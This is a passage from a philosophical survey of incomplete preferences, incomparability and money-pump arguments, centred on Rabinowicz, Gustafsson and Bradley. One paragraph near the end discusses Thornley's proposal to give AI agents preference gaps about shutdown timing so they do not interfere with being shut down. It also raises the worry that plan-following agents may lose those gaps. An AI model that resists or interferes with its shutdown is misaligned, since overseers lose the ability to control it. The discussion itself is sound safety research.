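So far every ordering has been complete. Suppose a traveller ranks *a+* above *a* and *b+* above *b*, but has a gap between each Galápagos trip and each Peru trip. She does not prefer X's outcome in either state, so there are no distances to compare. A critic can say she may also have a gap between X and Y. If so, K contains an ordering that does not rank X above Y, so X is not better than Y. Rabinowicz admits this is a weak point in his argument.

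He first replies that such gaps might not be permissible. If they are, he thinks it is usually permissible to fill them too, so the traveller could come to prefer the Galápagos, prefer Peru, or be indifferent. He then adds a condition on permissible orderings, which he calls well-roundedness. If a permissible ordering has gaps among any set of items, and there are permissible ways of completing it over that set, then over that set it must contain exactly what some group of those completions have in common. The idea is that a person with gaps she could fill is neutral between the ways of filling them.

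Every permissible completion ranks X above Y, so the traveller must prefer X to Y, even though she does not prefer X's outcome in any state. She must also be indifferent between Y and Z, because every completion ranks them equally, so Switch holds for people with gaps in their preferences.

Well-roundedness is plausible, but it assumes an answer to the question in dispute. The critic's traveller has a gap between X and Y although every completion of her preferences would rank X higher, and under this condition that gap is a mistake. She could answer that she is not neutral between the completions. She sees reasons on both sides but has accepted no way of balancing them, so she need not now prefer what she would prefer if she had accepted one.

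Francis and Gustafsson offer a way to convince the traveller without completions, by looking at the considerations that make up her preferences. In their example, a coin decides whether you become a lawyer, which pays better, or a poet, which is more fulfilling. You may choose which career goes with heads, and one arrangement adds a dollar to whichever salary you get. The two arrangements are equally good for fulfilment, since each gives the same chance of becoming a poet. The one with the extra dollar is better for pay. The other isn't better overall in any respect you care about, so you should prefer the one with the dollar, without having to decide how much fulfilment is worth. The traveller can reason the same way about wildlife, history and price. This gives her a better reason to prefer X than the mere fact that her possible future selves would agree on it.

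### When a gap seems to be required

Well-roundedness cannot be applied if no permissible preference or indifference could fill a gap. Bales and colleagues proposed a case of this kind, and Rabinowicz uses a variant that Luc Bovens suggested to him. Let *a* be the very painful death of one's mother and *b* the very painful death of one's father. In *a+* and *b+*, the dying parent suffers slightly less. It seems impermissible to prefer either parent's death to the other's.

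Rabinowicz resists the idea that one could be indifferent between the two deaths, because indifference seems to mean not caring which parent dies. In response to Graham Oddie, he concedes that indifference may be compatible with caring very much, but he has another argument. One should certainly prefer *a+* to *a*, since it spares one's mother some pain. If one were also indifferent between *a* and *b*, one would have to prefer *a+* to *b*, and so prefer one's mother's death to one's father's because it would hurt a little less. Rabinowicz thinks that no one ought to have this preference. That leaves a gap, where one neither prefers one death to the other nor is indifferent between them, and on his definition the two deaths are then incomparable.

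The argument against indifference is good. The claim that neither preference is permissible rests only on intuition, and a sceptic could say that such a preference is disloyal without being mistaken about value. But if the claim is right, the explanation of why X is better does not cover this case.

It also leads to a paradox. Rabinowicz finds it compelling that two actions are incomparable if their outcomes are incomparable in every state, a principle he calls Incomparability. Suppose Y leads to the father's death on heads and the mother's on tails, and Z leads to the mother's on heads and the father's on tails. The outcomes are incomparable whichever way the coin lands, so Y and Z are incomparable by this principle. But they are equally good by Switch, and two actions cannot be both incomparable and equally good.

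Switch seems no weaker here than it did in the holiday case, since it is hard to see why it should matter which parent is assigned to heads. Rabinowicz had circulated a version of the chapter by 2016 and had essentially finished it by 2017. He held it back in the hope of resolving the paradox, but published it without a solution.

The conflict extends to Hare's Problem itself. X leads to the mother's death on heads and the father's on tails. X and Y give each parent the same chance of dying, but whichever parent dies, the death is slightly less painful under X. Switch and Dominance imply that X is better than Y, while the Incomparability principle implies that the two are incomparable. It would be strange if a son or daughter had no decisive reason to choose X.

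Rabinowicz thinks neither principle can be criticised directly, but the case against Incomparability looks stronger than he allows. Incomparability bases the overall comparison of two actions on how they compare given each state, and his own example of the two $1 bets shows that such a step can fail. He also holds that a traveller with a gap between the Galápagos and Peru should be indifferent between Y and Z if she is permitted to fill the gap. Someone who accepts Incomparability must say that a person with the same gap should not be indifferent if she is not permitted to fill it. Rabinowicz's argument for indifference no longer applies when there is no permissible way to fill the gap, but that is no reason to think that indifference is wrong.

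Francis and Gustafsson do not discuss the paradox, but their four gambles supply an argument that still applies. Let the third outcome, *c*, be the very painful deaths of both parents, which is plainly worse than losing one. If you are indifferent to swaps between *c* and the death of one parent in equally probable states, then by their reasoning you must also be indifferent to swaps between the mother's death and the father's. To keep Incomparability, you have to reject transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or indifference to swaps in which one outcome is clearly worse. Given Allais's problem, the Sure-Thing Principle is the most likely to be rejected, so the paradox is not quite resolved, but keeping Incomparability requires giving up more than it first appears to.

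### Negative Dominance and the case for complete preferences

Someone who prefers X to Y can still keep part of the idea behind Complementary Dominance by accepting Negative Dominance, which allows that preference. Lederman (2023) states the principle for preferences in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. Under this principle, a person who strictly prefers one lottery to another must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

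Mira's marbles and matchsticks are a problem for this principle too. In what Lederman calls the Hard Game, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles on heads, and gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks on tails. She has a gap between each of these results and what she already owns. By Negative Dominance, she should not prefer to play. But on average, she gains one matchstick and one marble by playing.

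Lederman's argument that she should play does not simply assume that averages settle the matter. It starts with a four-sided die:

| Roll | Die Roll | Improved Die Roll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gain 4 matchsticks | Gain 4 matchsticks |
| 2 | Lose 4 matchsticks | Lose 4 matchsticks, gain 4 marbles |
| 3 | Gain 4 marbles | Gain 4 marbles |
| 4 | Lose 4 marbles | Lose 4 marbles, gain 4 matchsticks |

The original Die Roll combines a fair bet in matchsticks with a fair bet in marbles. Mira is indifferent to each bet, so by Independence she should be indifferent to the combination. The Improved Die Roll adds marbles or matchsticks to two of the results, so she should prefer it to not playing. On rolls 2 and 3 of the improved version, she gains four marbles and loses an average of two matchsticks. On rolls 1 and 4, she gains four matchsticks and loses an average of two marbles. Replacing each pair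 with its average gives the Hard Game. By Independence, she should be indifferent between the Hard Game and the Improved Die Roll, so she should prefer the Hard Game to not playing.

If Mira's gaps are rational, either Negative Dominance or Independence must be given up, unless one denies that she may value each item evenly and be neutral about risk. Lederman does not choose between them. He finds it baffling that she should have to prefer a coin toss between two prizes to what she owns when she prefers neither prize to it. He also constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance but gives up Independence. But he cannot explain why Independence should fail for someone with no aversion to risk, and Allais's problem does not help explain it.

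Switch does not settle the Hard Game, because swapping its results leaves the same two prizes, neither of which Mira prefers to what she has. K may settle it. Suppose the permissible orderings give matchsticks weights between 0.2 and 0.8, give marbles the remaining weight, and rank gambles by their average value. At 0.2, heads is worth −0.8 and tails 2.8, and at 0.8 these values are reversed. The average is 1 at every weight, so every ordering ranks playing above not playing, and playing is therefore better. Negative Dominance then fails for the same reason as Complementary Dominance, which is that each ordering ranks some prize above what Mira has, but no prize ranks above it in every ordering. Tarsney and colleagues count Rabinowicz among those who have good reason to accept Negative Dominance, but he has better reason to reject it if K contains orderings like these.

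Tarsney and colleagues use the principle to argue against incommensurability itself. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incommensurable, and a coin decides how two people, Ann and Ben, will live:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann an artist, Ben a banker | Ann a banker, Ben an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, Ann's life slightly improved | Both bankers |

Each lottery gives Ann and Ben an even chance of either career, but only Lottery 2 includes the improvement for Ann. Lottery 2 gives her better prospects and leaves Ben's unchanged, so it seems better overall. Yet neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of Lottery 1, since each comparison involves swapping an artist's life for a banker's. Negative Dominance therefore implies that Lottery 2 is not better. One way to avoid this conflict is to deny that the two lives are incommensurable.

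This is weak support for complete rankings. Tarsney and colleagues themselves show that, when lotteries have infinitely many possible outcomes, Negative Dominance can conflict with the principle about people's prospects even if all outcomes are completely ranked. So at least one of the two principles has exceptions whether or not outcomes are completely ranked. Lederman likewise sees Mira's puzzle as only slight evidence that rational preferences must be complete. He suggests that the value of gambles may be disorderly without casting doubt on how outcomes compare.

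Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in incommensurability would most naturally replace Negative Dominance with a weaker principle, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Lottery 2 meets this condition because its outcome on heads is better than both outcomes of Lottery 1 if the artist's life is at least as good as the banker's, and its outcome on tails is better than both if the banker's life is better.

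This repair, like Rabinowicz's defence of X, depends on completions, and he has none for the deaths of two parents. Broome does, because on his vagueness view every sharpening of "better" either ranks the two deaths or makes them equally bad, even if it would be wrong for their child to prefer either. If Switch holds on every sharpening, Y and Z are definitely equally good, and the paradox does not arise. But Broome must then accept as definitely true that either one parent's death is worse than the other's or the two are exactly equally bad.

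## Can a person with incomplete preferences be led step by step into a loss?

A traveller holds the discounted Galápagos trip, *a+*, and has a preference gap between each Galápagos trip and each Peru trip. Someone offers to swap her trip for the full-price Peru trip, *b*, and she may accept. The same person then offers to swap *b* for the full-price Galápagos trip, *a*, and again she may accept. If she makes both swaps, she has the same trip she started with but has lost the discount.

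A money pump is a series of offers that an agent accepts one by one, ending with something worse than what they could have kept. Agents can suffer the same kind of loss even when no one is trying to exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells a case of Broome's in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, Abraham may set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may turn back. But by then he has damaged Isaac's trust, so he has done worse than if he had refused to set out.

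Rabinowicz's chapter on risk does not discuss money pumps. His best-known papers on them are about cyclic preferences, where the agent strictly prefers to make every trade. Incomplete preferences are importantly different, because an agent with a preference gap between two options has no preference for trading one for the other.

### Pumping someone with cyclic preferences

Suppose a man owns *x*. He prefers *y* to *x*, *z* to *y*, and *x* to *z*, in each case strongly enough to pay $1 for the exchange. If someone offers him the three exchanges in turn, these are the possible results:

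| Trades made | Result |
|---|---|
| None | *x* |
| One | *y*, and $1 poorer |
| Two | *z*, and $2 poorer |
| Three | *x*, and $3 poorer |

He prefers each result to the one above it, but he also prefers the first to the last. Such preferences can arise for understandable reasons. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) borrows an example about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. Between any two boxes, only one colour differs enough in shade for the buyer to notice, and it is a different colour for each pair. If he always prefers the box with the nicer shade of that colour, his preferences can form a cycle.

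If the offers stop as soon as he refuses one, he can protect himself by backward induction, which means working out what he would do at the last step, then at the step before it, and so on to the present. He would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave him with *x* and $3 poorer. He would rather have *y* and be $1 poorer, so he would refuse the second. Knowing this, he accepts the first offer and ends with something he prefers to *x*. Rabinowicz had argued in 1995 that foresight stops the pump in this way.

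In the 2000 paper he shows that it does not stop a persistent exploiter, who repeats any refused offer at the next of the three stages. The man will accept whatever he is offered at the last stage, since no more offers will follow. At the second stage, refusing would only mean making one fewer trade in the end, and he prefers each result in the table to the one with one fewer trade. The same is true at the first stage. So he makes all three trades, although he foresees that they will cost him $3 and leave him with *x*.

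Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published a simpler pump in 2020. Gustafsson calls it the Upfront Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The man owns *x* and can exchange it for *x* minus $1. If he refuses, he can exchange it for *z*, and if he refuses that, for *y*. Accepting any offer ends the series. He would take *y* at the last offer, so the second offer is in effect a choice between *z* and *y*, and he would take *z*. The first offer is therefore a choice between *x* minus $1 and *z*, so he pays the dollar. He could have kept *x* without paying if he had refused every offer.

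The simpler Upfront Money Pump also needs a weaker assumption. In the version with repeated offers, the man must trust that he will choose rationally later, even at points he could reach only by choosing irrationally. Rabinowicz replied that in a short series the man could treat such irrational choices as isolated mistakes. The question does not arise in the upfront version, because the rational choice ends the series at once.

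### What Rabinowicz concludes from exploitation

Rabinowicz shows that people with cyclic preferences can be exploited, but he denies that this alone makes the preferences irrational. An attitude can have bad consequences and still be well grounded. For example, someone who expects to be brainwashed has good reason not to trust her future opinions, yet a bookmaker can exploit the difference between her present and future probabilities.

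He develops this view in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006), a reply to Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia. Levi held that the man in the repeated pump never chooses an option when a better one is available to him. At the first offer, the man can predict his later choices but not control them, so he cannot choose then to refuse all three offers. On Levi's view, the $3 is a kind of tax on the man's preferences and does not show that they are irrational.

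Rabinowicz answers that the man might have been able to decide on the whole series at once but not have done so. He would still lose his money because he takes the offers one at a time, which Rabinowicz calls being disunified in one's decisions. Rabinowicz concludes that a money pump supports only the conditional advice that if you want to be free to decide things one by one, you had better not have cyclic preferences. He thinks transitivity has a strong claim to be a requirement of reason, but that one must show this in some other way.

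The diagnosis also fits the traveller with gaps in her preferences, though he does not apply it to her. If she could choose once from *a+*, *b* and *a*, she would never take *a*. Neither paper addresses whether someone with gaps can be money-pumped. A note in the paper on Levi comes closest. It reports Levi's view that a person with unresolved conflicts may choose in a circle when offered two options at a time, even though his preferences, all things considered, contain no cycle and only leave the options unranked. If Levi is right, some preferences that appear cyclic are actually incomplete.

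### From a permitted loss to a required one

Rabinowicz's pumps, as they stand, do not work on the traveller. Backward induction requires a definite prediction about the last step, but her preferences have a gap there, so she may take either *b* or *a*. In the 2000 paper, Rabinowicz notes that the method, as usually described, is well defined only for an agent who never faces a tie. He is thinking of indifference, but a gap causes the same difficulty. An exploiter therefore cannot count on the traveller to make the losing trade. She may stop at *b*, in which case he has only swapped one trip for another.

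Gustafsson tries to close this gap and show that rational preferences must be complete. He starts from a case with the same structure as the two trades and argues that it is irrational to make both knowingly, because the traveller pays for something she could have kept for free. If her preferences are rational, one of the two choices must be irrational. Choosing *a* over *b* is not, because by then *a+* is no longer available and she prefers neither remaining trip to the other. So giving up *a+* must be the irrational choice. Since the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what she does later, giving up *a+* is irrational even if she then keeps *b*.

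This gives people with gaps a rule of caution: do not take a step that might lead to something worse than the alternative and cannot lead to anything better. The rule blocks the simple pump. Gustafsson then builds another, the Precaution Money Pump, that works because the agent follows the rule. Put in terms of holidays, the traveller holds a Galápagos trip with $20 off and knows that she will get up to four offers:

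| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Galápagos, $10 off | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Galápagos, full price | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Peru, $10 off | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Peru, full price | Keeps Galápagos, $20 off |

At offer 4 she faces a gap and might accept or refuse. At offer 3, refusing might therefore leave her with Peru at full price, which is worse than Peru with $10 off, and cannot get her anything she prefers to the discounted trip. If she is cautious, she must accept. At offer 2 she is in effect choosing between the full-price Galápagos trip and Peru with $10 off, which is another gap. At offer 1, refusing might leave her with the full-price Galápagos trip and cannot get her anything she prefers to the Galápagos with $10 off. So she must accept here too, and she loses $10 she could have kept by refusing all four offers.

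The argument relies on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. This is why she might accept offer 4 just after refusing a cheaper trip to the same place. Suppose she instead follows a rule of never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would then refuse offer 4, because she has turned down Peru with $10 off, and offer 2, because she has turned down the Galápagos with $10 off. Refusing offer 1 can now lead only to Peru with $10 off, which is not worse than accepting, or to her original trip, which is better. If she is cautious, she will now refuse offer 1, and the pump fails.

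Separability also has an awkward consequence for the simple pump. Suppose the traveller is certain that, once she has chosen Peru, she would never swap it for a full-price Galápagos trip. If no further offer is coming, she may exchange *a+* for *b*. But if she knows that someone will offer her *a* afterwards, Gustafsson's argument implies that the exchange is irrational, even though she is certain to refuse it. It is hard to see why an offer she will turn down should matter. Gustafsson replies that her certainty would undermine his argument only if it made a later departure from her rule irrational, which Separability excludes. This reply is consistent, but it makes his whole case depend on Separability.

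Even if the argument succeeds, it counts against gaps in preferences, not against incommensurable options, which people with complete preferences can also face. Rabinowicz's argument that X is better than Y in Hare's Problem would be safer without gaps, since travellers with gaps were its weak point.

### Do past choices matter?

Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, discusses a puzzle by Brian Hedden in which nobody exploits you. Box A holds tickets for a safari, and box B holds tickets for a scuba-diving holiday. You have a gap in your preferences between the two, and adding $50 to either would not close it. On Monday you must put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take one box. If you put the money in with the safari and then take the scuba holiday, you have lost $50, because you could have had the scuba holiday with the money.

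Gustafsson's caution does not help here, since both of Monday's choices carry the same risk. He discusses a money pump of the same form but does not rely on it, because the exploiter might only end up trading one good for another. Bradley thinks the waste alone is enough of a problem. He sets out three claims that cannot all be true: preferences can be incomplete, an option is permissible if you prefer no available option to it, and it is impermissible to take the box without the money on Tuesday. He gives up the second.

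On his view, when your preferences don't settle which option to take, some ways of selecting one are more rational than others. Putting the money in the safari box on Monday commits you to picking that box on Tuesday, even if you made no conscious plan, much as asserting something commits you to its logical consequences. Bradley supports this by considering the complete rankings that fit your preferences. On Tuesday, some of them favour the scuba holiday over the safari with $50. But on those rankings, you should have put the money in the scuba box on Monday, so none of them supports putting it in the safari box and then picking scuba.

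*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* (2022) defends the opposite view, that a person who leads herself into such a loss need not be less rational than one who avoids it. Its main argument compares two travellers. One has turned down a discounted Galápagos trip for a full-price Peru trip, and the other has turned down a discounted Peru trip for a full-price Galápagos trip. Each can now choose between the two full-price trips. To avoid a loss, the first must stay with Peru and the second with the Galápagos. But they face the same two options, so a comparison of those options can't favour Peru for one traveller and the Galápagos for the other. Only their past choices differ, and letting those decide seems to be the sunk-cost fallacy, like finishing a useless canal because one has already dug half of it.

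The comparison with sunk costs is weaker than it looks, because the traveller who stays with Peru gives up nothing that she prefers, while someone who finishes the canal chooses something worse than stopping. The 2022 paper accepts this difference. It allows her to use the past to decide when her preferences don't settle the choice, but denies that she has to.

The paper supports this with a case of two parents who share the same preferences for their child. One parent chooses between two incommensurable goods, and the other can then keep the chosen good or swap it for a slightly worse version of the rejected one. The child may end up with less than it could have had, even though neither parent could have done better by changing only his or her own choice. According to the paper, one person choosing at two times is in the same position. This assumes that she cannot settle at the start what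 she will do later, but a single person often can. The paper's conclusion is therefore most convincing for someone who cannot hold to a plan.

The philosopher Edward McClennen recommends holding to a plan, which he calls resolute choice. Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute person can escape his pump if at least one outcome is an acceptable choice from the whole set. But he treats resoluteness as a useful ability that people have to different degrees, not a requirement of reason. He prefers what he calls wise choice, in which a person considers only the plans she expects to carry out. Carrying out a plan is easier with a gap in preferences than with a cycle. To stop after two trades, the man with cyclic preferences must refuse a third that he wants to make, unless adopting the plan has changed his preferences. The traveller who plans to keep Peru never has to act against a preference.

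Broome's different answer, which he also gave about Sartre's student, is that people may change their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a person who switches careers presents a puzzle only if she does not repudiate her earlier choice. A change of mind describes Abraham at the foot of the mountain well, but it does not cover a traveller who knows about both trades in advance, makes them within a minute of each other and never reconsiders.

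Nien-hê Hsieh argues that someone who keeps switching careers has misunderstood what makes a career worth choosing, since success in one takes commitment. This argument is plausible for careers but weak for holiday bookings. Chang's answer is more general. She says that when the reasons we are given don't settle a choice, we can create a reason by committing ourselves to one option. Herlitz objects that theories that add a second step of this kind violate a plausible consistency condition and so allow money pumps of their own, though further conditions on that step might prevent them.

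The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving artificial agents preference gaps between earlier and later shutdown, so that they have no reason to interfere with being shut down. One objection is that these gaps would make the agents exploitable. Thornley and Sami Petersen reply with rules under which an agent considers its past options or whole plans when choosing. Critics worry that an agent that sticks to one plan will behave as if its preferences were complete, which could defeat the purpose of the gaps.

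### Trading after the toss

The problems of risk and sequence can arise together. The following example is inferred from Rabinowicz's model, but he doesn't discuss it. A traveller with gaps in her preferences chooses X over Y in Hare's Problem, as he thinks she should. X gives her *a+* on heads and *b+* on tails. After the toss, someone offers to swap her *a+* for *b* if the coin landed heads, or her *b+* for *a* if it landed tails. She has a gap in both cases and may accept. If she would accept either offer, she will get *b* on heads and *a* on tails, which is what Y would have given her.

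Since the coin lands only one way, she makes only one trade, and she never ends up with less than she could have had. The loss appears only when we compare her prospects before the toss. A rule against taking anything worse than what she has turned down would not stop her, because on heads, for example, Y would also have given her *b*.

A small fee makes the loss certain. Suppose she starts with Y and pays $1 to exchange it for X, which is worth it to her because each discount is more than $1. If she then trades after the toss, she ends up with the trip Y would have given her but is $1 poorer, however the coin landed. The rule of caution that blocked the simple pump does not forbid her to pay, because paying might also get her something she prefers to Y.

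No complete permissible ordering allows both trades. To trade *a+* for *b* on heads, she must rank *b* at least as high as *a+*, and to trade *b+* for *a* on tails, she must rank *a* at least as high as *b+*. Since *a+* ranks above *a*, and *b+* above *b*, *b* would then rank above itself. Rabinowicz's reply to Broome about Sartre's student relied on the same kind of cycle.

A traveller who fills the gap in her preferences and keeps to the resulting ranking will therefore make at most one of the trades. If she settles on Peru, she may give up *a+* on heads, but she will keep *b+* on tails. Her ranking must be the same however the coin lands. If she would come to prefer Peru after heads and the Galápagos after tails, she loses the discount in both cases, even though she never acts against a preference she has at the time.

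This solution is unavailable if the gap is required, as Rabinowicz thinks it may be when the outcomes are the painful deaths of one's two parents. Suppose a daughter would exchange her mother's easier death for her father's harder one if the coin lands heads, and her father's easier death for her mother's harder one if it lands tails. Either way, she gives up the slight relief that X offers. She cannot avoid this loss by ranking the deaths, because no ranking is permissible. Bradley's defence does not clearly help her either, since it relies on a complete ranking that supports each step. She can still resolve before the toss to refuse any exchange. To do so, she needs no preference between the deaths, only the ability to stick to a decision, and Rabinowicz does not think she must have that ability to be rational.
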